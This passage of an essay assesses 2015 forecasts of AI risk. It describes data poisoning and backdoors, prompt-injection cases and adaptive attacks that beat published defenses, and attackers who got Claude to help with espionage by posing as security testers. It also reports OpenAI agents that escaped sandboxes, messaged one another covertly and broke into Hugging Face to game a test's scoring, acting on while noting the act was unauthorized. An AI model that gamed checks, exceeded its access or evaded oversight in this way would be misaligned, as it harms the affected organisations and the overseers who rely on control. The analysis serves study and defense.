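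Researchers gave little attention to such comparisons. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking machine learning published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none included the attacker's own labor. Human skill mattered in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible, where the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

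In a survey cited by Raff and colleagues, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to making models robust. Raff and his co-authors think most of the others are right not to, and they explain why with a simple calculation. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that a robust model gives up. If all errors are equally harmful, the two models perform equally well when *z* = *A* × *p*. With an accuracy of 95 percent and attacks making up 1 percent of inputs, a robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points before it does worse than the ordinary one.

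Their calculation favors robust models because it assumes that they handle attacks as reliably as normal inputs. The leaderboard figures are more realistic: moving from the undefended network in the table to the best defended one lowers accuracy by 1.1 points on normal images and raises it by 73.71 points on attacked ones. At those rates, the defense reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than about 1.5 percent of all inputs. If the comparison uses the stronger reference model in *VanillaBench*, the threshold is about 7 percent.

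Carmakers and banks might reasonably decide otherwise, since a successful attack can do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much harm, the first threshold falls from 1.5 to about 0.015 percent of inputs. Even that is a high rate for road signs, where no confirmed attack is known.

Other safeguards often cost less than a robust model. Apruzzese and colleagues found that a spammer on Facebook had to get past several layers of filters. The first layers blocked people who sent large numbers of test messages, and the results were delayed, so a spammer could not easily learn what had worked.

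### Verdict on altered stop signs

Researchers were right that ordinary image-recognition networks misread slightly altered inputs. This happens even when the altered images are printed and viewed in daylight, and more than a decade of work has only partly fixed it. The forecast that attackers would exploit this weakness to cause crashes has not come true. That forecast depended on what attackers want and how hard their alternatives are, which the experiments did not test.

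Dietterich and Horvitz deserve less blame for this than researchers who predicted such crashes. Their 2015 examples of new attack surfaces did not include altered signs or images, so the weakness supports only their general claim that AI creates new attack surfaces. The weakness is an error learned in training, like those of Epic's first sepsis model.

Computed adversarial examples have caused almost no known harm compared with attacks on ordinary software. Phishing pages that evade AI detectors do cause harm, but they use tricks that are older than those detectors.

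The two men proposed that an AI system monitor itself for abnormal behavior, but many defenses built into neural networks failed as soon as someone seriously attacked them. Memory of earlier frames, stored maps and layers of separate filters have worked better, because an attacker who fools the model must still get past them.

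## Poisoned data and hidden instructions: the attacks that came

In their October 2015 article, Dietterich and Horvitz named the manipulation of training data, known as data poisoning, as a way to attack AI. Researchers' favorite example of an attack was altered road signs. Five months after the article, a chatbot at Horvitz's own company seemed to prove the two men right about data poisoning.

Data poisoning turned out to require few resources, but most known attacks on language models work differently. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text in a web page, e-mail or file, and a language model treats it as an instruction. None of the 2015 texts mentions this kind of attack.

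### Tay: training or repetition?

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot named Tay that imitated the slang of a teenage girl. Its engineers had trained it on anonymized public data and lines by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Within hours, someone on the message board 4chan urged others to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, many of them abusive, and Microsoft took it offline.

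Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologized two days after the launch but did not explain what the company had overlooked, according to Vanian's *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

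The attack on Tay was data poisoning only if users' messages changed the model, so that it later produced abuse in other conversations. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a forerunner of MITRE's ATLAS collection, classifies it as data poisoning. According to the page, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users exploited this.

Much of the abuse can be explained more simply by a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were repeated from users in this way, according to an article archived in the AI Incident Database. Users could then share a screenshot of the tweet without the request that had produced it.

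Other offensive replies came without such a request. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. IEEE Spectrum took this as a sign that Tay had learned from trolls. The machine-learning researcher Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, thought the abuse was already in the data Microsoft had used before the launch. He found that one witty reply duplicated a month-old tweet, and wrote that most of the replies that drew attention were near copies of old text. He thought Tay may not have learned from its conversations at all. A writer on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) first claimed that Tay had reused text planted by users, then searched for examples and withdrew the claim.

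Outsiders could not settle this without Microsoft's records. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) agreed that Tay was designed to incorporate users' text, but objected to calling this "learning". Tay is therefore a clear case of people turning an AI system against its maker, but only weak evidence for the route that Dietterich and Horvitz described. The repeat function and the apparent lack of a filter for words such as "Hitler" were ordinary design faults, which Microsoft could fix without retraining Tay. Its next chatbot, Zo, refused to discuss politics or religion.

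### What it costs to poison a training set

Modern language and image models learn from billions of web pages and pictures, far more than anyone can check. Hundreds of papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, but most assumed the attacker could get that data into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could do this.

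A large image dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions. People who train models on it download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures it returns. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million pictures, for $60 a year.

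Carlini and colleagues tested whether people still downloaded image datasets distributed as lists of links. They bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without returning any images. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The researchers then tested the effect on a model of their own. Replacing 1,000 pictures in their copy of LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, was enough to make the model give a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60 percent of attempts. An attacker could not change the captions and so had to replace pictures whose captions were already suitable. The researchers therefore allowed $1,000 for domains in this test.

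Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produced twice a month on a predictable schedule. An attacker could change an article shortly before the snapshot reached it, and the false text would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon corrected the live page.

The team also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose. It searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. The only match belonged to a domain-name speculator and returned advertisements. This search could not detect other ways of poisoning data, and it is now several years old.

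Dataset publishers can defend against swapped pictures with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers warned them. But these checks also reject pictures that a website has merely resized. About 183 million of the pictures in LAION-400M had changed within nine months of its release, so a strict check would reject nearly half the dataset. The team found nothing malicious in the sample of domains it inspected.

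### How few documents are enough

Researchers had usually expressed how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be hard to poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1 percent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power, and also trained the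 two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the trigger does. Here, the model should write normally until it encountered the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity:

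perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

In this formula, *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is much higher. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

| Parameters | Training tokens at the standard ratio | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
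|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. One likely reason is that larger models see more clean text but also need fewer examples to learn.

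The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train a model to behave as an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

For the largest model, 250 documents is about 600 times fewer than the old assumption implied. Getting that many into a training set looks feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

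Still, the experiments did not demonstrate a complete attack. Gibberish output is easy to measure but of limited use to a criminal, and more complicated behavior might take more documents. The largest model was also small compared with leading commercial ones. Most importantly, the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and earlier studies have had conflicting results on this. In a smaller experiment, the researchers' backdoor switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

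### Why a model can mistake text for an instruction

An attacker who poisons data must wait until someone trains a model on it, whereas prompt injection works on a finished model. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize a web page that contains a hidden sentence telling AI systems to recommend a certain shop. The model should treat that sentence as part of the page, but may follow it as an instruction instead.

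This can happen because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page. It then calculates the probability of each possible next token from the whole sequence:

*p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

A language model has no separate input for commands. Developers can mark where each part of the text begins and train the model to prioritize their instructions, but the model learns only a tendency to do so, and no other software enforces that priority.

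Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, that is easier to prevent. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a customer's name. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the name to the database separately, so that it never runs the name as a command. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that many people wrongly equate the two problems, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. It said prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the same way, because a language model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

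Prompt injection also differs from ordinary malware. Malware is code that often exploits a programming error, which the software's maker can later correct. Security programs can recognize known malware by its traces, as Dietterich and Horvitz proposed. An injected instruction can be a polite English sentence, which an attacker can keep rewording. It needs no code of its own, because the assistant already has permission to open files or send e-mail.

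A report from Harvard's Belfer Center attributes attacks on AI in general to limits of the algorithms rather than to mistakes in code. Dietterich and Horvitz had written that AI is as vulnerable to cyberattack as any other software, but language models that read text from strangers turned out to be more vulnerable.

Other experts did not foresee the change either. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* gave adversarial examples and data poisoning as its examples of how attackers might exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

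### EchoLeak and later leaks from AI assistants

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's e-mail and documents. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question on a related subject, Copilot might retrieve that e-mail along with confidential material, follow the instructions and send some of the material to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the e-mail or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

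Such a flaw can be hard to fix permanently, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT. Researchers at the security company Radware found that a single e-mail could make ChatGPT's research tool leak data from a user's inbox. OpenAI then forbade ChatGPT to modify web addresses, which the attack had used to carry the stolen data. This blocked one way of sending data out, but the model could still treat an e-mail as an instruction. Radware's Zvika Babo found a way to leak data through addresses that ChatGPT did not need to modify. He reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

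Some of these flaws also involve conventional mistakes. In January 2026 the security company Varonis described an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot's protection against data leaks applied only to the first request, so an attacker could get around it by repeating the request. Microsoft has fixed this too, according to *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026).

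Researchers continue to find such flaws. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. All four attacks relied on the same basic weakness, and the targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant.

### Hidden instructions on the open web

All these leaks were demonstrations by researchers, like the stop signs with stickers. But unlike the stickers, prompt injection is now being used by people outside research. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google examined an archive of two to three billion web pages a month and found that malicious injections rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

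Many of the hidden instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI system to "tweet like a bird", or attempts to influence summaries and search results. Others were more dangerous, including ten that Forcepoint published and Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One gave an AI agent complete directions for making a $5,000 PayPal payment. Others told coding assistants to delete files or asked for secret access keys.

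Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspected that organized tools were involved. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

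These findings show that people are attempting such attacks, but not that the attacks have succeeded. A search of web pages can find hidden instructions without showing whether any agent followed them, and Google's 32 percent is a relative increase, which does not measure how common such pages are. Confirmed victims are much harder to find than attempts. Some thefts may go unnoticed, because a leak like EchoLeak would leave the user with a normal-looking answer.

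### Defenses that passed easy tests

Many researchers have published defenses against prompt injection and reported that almost no attacks got through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users themselves to get around a model's rules. The team that exposed the defenses' weakness included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop leading models.

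Most of the original tests had used a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack software. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defense. Their programs proposed an attack, scored the model's response, kept the most promising versions and tried again. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past the defenses. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defenses, although most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

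Two of the simplest defenses show why. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a standard set of tasks for AI agents, the fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not stop this attack, because the model carries out the malicious task in order to fulfil that request.

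A low success rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly, and sending 300 e-mails costs almost nothing. If each e-mail has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

The tests were deliberately severe, so an ordinary criminal might not succeed 90 percent of the time. The researchers gave themselves plenty of computing power and, in some cases, full knowledge of the model. They also tested each defense separately, whereas a company can combine several. Still, the results show that a defense can stop nearly all known attacks and fail against new ones. Computer scientists had already learned this from the failed defenses of image-recognition networks, but Nasr and colleagues think the tests used for language models are even weaker than the ones used for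 image recognition a decade ago.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The NCSC advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends conventional safeguards that restrict a system's actions, rather than relying on keeping malicious text out. If an assistant can read private files but cannot send data outside the company, a hidden instruction cannot make it leak them. Forcepoint, quoted by Help Net Security, similarly says that a program that can only summarize pages is low-risk, while one that can send e-mail or make payments is a valuable target.

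The agency points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. Their software works out which actions a task requires from the user's request alone, before any model reads outside text. A web page can then supply information, such as a price, but cannot add a payment to the plan. Like Replit's separate databases, this safeguard works even when the model makes a mistake. But some useful tasks depend on instructions in the outside text. If a user tells an assistant to "do whatever this e-mail from my boss asks", the software cannot work out the required actions from the request alone.

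### Verdict on data poisoning and prompt injection

Dietterich and Horvitz were right that AI would create new attack surfaces, and attackers have targeted them. Manipulating training data, the specific method they named, is cheap and effective in experiments, but the evidence that real attackers use it is weak. Tay is the best-known case, but much of what it wrote repeated what users had written. Prompt injection has become the more active threat, but it supports only their general claim because it changes neither the training data nor any preferences stored in the system.

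The known harm so far is mainly Microsoft's embarrassment over Tay and flaws that researchers reported before anyone was known to have exploited them. Nobody has compared the losses from prompt injection with those from stolen passwords and unpatched programs, so its share of the damage from cyberattacks is unknown.

Dietterich and Horvitz's most useful advice was not to give high-stakes decisions to AI systems that might not survive a large-scale cyberattack. The NCSC now gives similar advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes it as saying that a task may not suit language models if its security "cannot tolerate the remaining risk". Companies have nevertheless connected assistants to e-mail, files and payment systems while the published defenses were still failing serious tests. The self-monitoring that Dietterich and Horvitz proposed has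 not solved the problem, and strict limits on what an assistant can do look more promising.

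## AI systems used as attackers, 2025 and 2026

In March 2015 Dietterich also warned that people would use AI to attack other computers. Stauth's press release paraphrases him as saying that cyberattacks would be among the most imminent malicious threats from computers, and that some of the field's first safety research should address them. The October article, by contrast, predicted that AI would help defenders.

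Horvitz still had little information on AI-assisted attacks when he testified to the Senate in 2022, but two well-documented cases have since appeared. State-backed spies ran the first in 2025, according to the company whose AI they used. Nobody directed the second, a break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

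Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The table shows how the work was divided.

| Stage | Claude | People |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Chose the targets and built the software that ran Claude |
| Survey of the networks | Cataloged systems at several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in (example) | Found a weakness and prepared an attack in 1 to 4 hours | Reviewed the plan and approved it in 2 to 10 minutes |
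| Use of stolen passwords | Collected and tested them | Authorized access to sensitive systems |
| Taking data (example) | Copied and sorted a database in 2 to 6 hours | Decided what to take in 5 to 20 minutes |

In the two examples that give times, people worked about 3 to 6 percent as long as Claude did. But they made the most important decisions, and they had to trick Claude into helping because Anthropic trains it to refuse such requests. They claimed to work for security companies testing their clients' defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

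Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group breached about one in six of its 30 targets. It is hard to tell from this rate how much Claude helped, because nobody knows how many targets the group would have breached without it. Claude also made errors like those lawyers encountered in court. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

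Some security researchers doubted that Claude had acted so independently. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic's report contains no technical traces, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could use to check the account. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it argued that defenders now need tools like Claude.

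The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. A skeptic might find the campaign less impressive because security teams already know those tools. Anthropic instead concludes that less skilled groups could copy the method, since it needs no special software. Both views can be right. The campaign was new in how much work a few people could supervise, with Claude sending several requests per second at its peak.

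It is hard to tell how many others have done the same. The malware catalog Malpedia lists more than 30 separately labeled actors under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, but some may not be cyberattackers. Anthropic also sees only how people use its own models.

Attacks not known to have involved AI as an attacker still set a high baseline for judging the damage done by those that did. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes two waves of self-spreading malware in May and June 2026. The first wave corrupted more than 170 software packages with a combined total of over 518 million downloads. The malware abused the settings files of AI coding assistants, so AI tools were among its targets, but the article does not suggest that an AI system ran it.

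### What tests of hacking skill measure

Before it disclosed the campaign, Anthropic had found in its own evaluations that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every six months. The figure shows that these abilities were increasing, but how to interpret the rate depends on the tasks used in the evaluations.

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face, has 898 such tasks. Each one gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before the incident.

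The other 700 tasks, or 78 percent, had therefore each been solved by at least one model. A given model's chance of solving a task on a single try could be much lower. Some of the tasks are impossible, because the designers could not always tell whether a flaw was exploitable, so the highest achievable score is below 100 percent.

Even an accurate score would not predict harm. The agent is given its target and the flaw in the test, while a real attacker has to find both and then avoid the people guarding the system. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Criminals using a public product would first have to get around those filters, as the spies did with Claude.

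### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers they were supposed to work in, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for companies and researchers. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

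OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| 2026 | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in a shared software library and used it to reach the internet | One team saw signs of both |
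| 27 June | Probed the research network | Traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4 and 5 July | Overloaded the library until it failed | Found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the library offline |
| 7 and 8 July | Started a new message board and got back onto the internet | Had resumed the tests |
| 10 to 13 July | Entered Hugging Face with passwords exposed online and flaws that nobody had known about | Did not notice |
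| 13 to 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers | Began investigating after an alert on 19 July |
| 20 July | – | Linked the activity to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The company said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared connected to tests of hacking skill, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

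Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

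The impossible tasks played a large part. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it.

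OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting their flags, so by OpenAI's account the attack did not raise their scores.

Accounts of the agents' motive differ somewhat. OpenAI lists the search for solutions online as a primary cause, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought the agents were looking for reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues found such cases too, but fewer. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

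The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their investigation and could remove non-public information. They could not assess the company's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' actions and reasoning, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They accepted no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

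### Which warning does the break-in support?

The break-in was a cyberattack, but Dietterich had warned about people "with malicious intent", and no such people were involved. It also doesn't fit the heading "programming errors". The agents got through because of flaws in the software of OpenAI's supplier and of Hugging Face, but no coding error caused them to attempt the break-in.

The behavior looks more like a learned error. OpenAI found that during one training run the research model cheated in increasingly elaborate ways, such as searching for hidden files, and that training then rewarded the cheating. Training on tasks where agents are allowed to cooperate probably also taught them to cooperate where they were not supposed to.

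The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is closest to the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", an unscored class among the October article's five, which covers machines that follow instructions too literally. The match is imperfect because some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," and the attack continued. Working out what people intended was therefore not enough to prevent it. The two men's advice that a system should stop and ask when in doubt fits better, since OpenAI now lists the lack of a safe way to give up on an impossible task as one of the causes.

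Dietterich and Horvitz came closer still in a less noticed passage of the same article, where they wrote that an autonomous system with access to dangerous resources and without careful human oversight "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". Their examples included financial markets and weapons. They put this under loss of control, not among their near-term classes of risk, and judged such risks to be very small and far in the future. They still asked for research on how even a temporary loss of control might happen. The two men described the danger well but misjudged its timing. Less than eleven years later, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for several days.

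### More incidents, and a lawsuit

Another break-in happened during a test by Anthropic, SC Media reports. An agent running on the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The agent then used passwords from one of those systems to get into a security company's computers. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), though a notice does not mean that the agents broke in.

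California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint says OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public by then. No court has tested these claims, and the figure of more than 80 counts losses of control, not successful attacks. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

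The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company found out only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The technical report says that an internal alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that OpenAI told Hugging Face where the attack had come from. But Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before that alert.

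### Does AI help defenders?

The October article's forecast that machine learning would recognize malware was safe. At a US National Academies workshop, a researcher who had worked on the idea since the late 1980s said it had become widely accepted that machine learning can group malware and spot anomalies. By 2021, Microsoft's security software, which uses AI among other techniques, was blocking 9.6 billion malware threats a year. That figure comes from *Applications for artificial intelligence in Department of Defense cyber missions* (2022), Microsoft's copy of Horvitz's testimony. It leaves out threats the software missed and does not separate AI's contribution from that of the other techniques.

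Abnormal behavior is harder to use as a signal, because attacks are rare and unusual events are common. Suppose a network records a million events a day, and ten belong to an attack. A detector that catches 90 percent of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest produces nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Security staff then face the same problem as nurses who get too many sepsis alerts. Participants at the National Academies workshop also raised false positives as a difficulty.

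OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. After the first alarm, staff found the message board but let the test continue, and the leaders who handled the second did not realize what the board meant. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in, according to IBTimes UK. The 2015 proposal was for a monitor that "intervenes or alerts", but alerts were not enough in these cases because the people who received them did not act in time.

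OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the July activity as unsafe. This is plausible, but such a claim is easy to make after the event. OpenAI's later review of the agents' reasoning used monitors that the company had improved with hindsight.

The October article did not mention a newer use of AI, finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploits them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, where teams built programs that searched open-source software for flaws without human help. At the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that the programs had found 54 flaws planted by the organizers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for such flaws. The average task cost about $152, very little for this kind of work.

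There are fewer figures for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the web browser Firefox, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The article does not say how many were repaired or how serious they were. People are also still looking for flaws, and on 3 November OpenAI announced higher rewards, up to $172,000, for outsiders who find them, in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

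### The balance between attack and defense

The same skill serves both sides. OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in the shared software library in June, and on 6 July OpenAI reported it to the library's maker so that it could be repaired. Who gains more depends partly on how good the tools are. In a simple invented example, a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find a share *p* of them independently, and the defenders repair theirs first. The attackers are left with

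100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

usable flaws. If each side finds 10 percent, that makes 9. If each finds 50 percent, the number rises to 25, and at 90 percent it is back to 9. Better tools on both sides could therefore make things worse before they make them better.

The example favors defenders because it assumes that everyone installs the repairs immediately. Anyone who has not installed them is exposed to every flaw the attackers know, which is 10 flaws at the first stage and 90 at the last. Slow updating would therefore become more dangerous as AI improves.

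Nobody has measured whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders. The number of flaws found measures how active defenders are, but not how many attacks they prevented. Attackers do not publish their results, and victims may never learn of a theft.

### Verdict on AI as attacker and defender

Dietterich was right that people would use AI to attack computers. The 2025 campaign closely matches his warning, if Anthropic's account is accurate. Claude let a few operators do much more work, but there is no evidence yet that they breached more targets than they would have without it. The campaign's known damage is small compared with that of the 2026 worms.

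The break-in at Hugging Face was more surprising. It should not count toward the cyberattack warning, because no person intended it and the two AAAI leaders had described dangers of this kind as far in the future.

Machine learning can recognize malware, as the October article predicted, but this was already well known in 2015. Monitoring for abnormal behavior warned OpenAI more than once in the weeks before the break-in, but the tests continued.

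## Pay since the 1970s and jobs for young workers since 2022

Dietterich and Horvitz listed five classes of risk in October 2015, and the last concerned jobs and pay. They partly blamed AI-based automation for the gap between output per person and the median wage, and Dietterich feared that jobs would disappear and a few owners would collect the gains. Economists can check the claim about wages against forty years of data, and Dietterich's fear became easier to test after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

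### How to measure the gap between output and pay

Economists usually compare pay with productivity, the output of an hour's work, because output per person can rise even if nobody produces more in an hour. This happens when more people take jobs, as American women did in the 1970s and 1980s.

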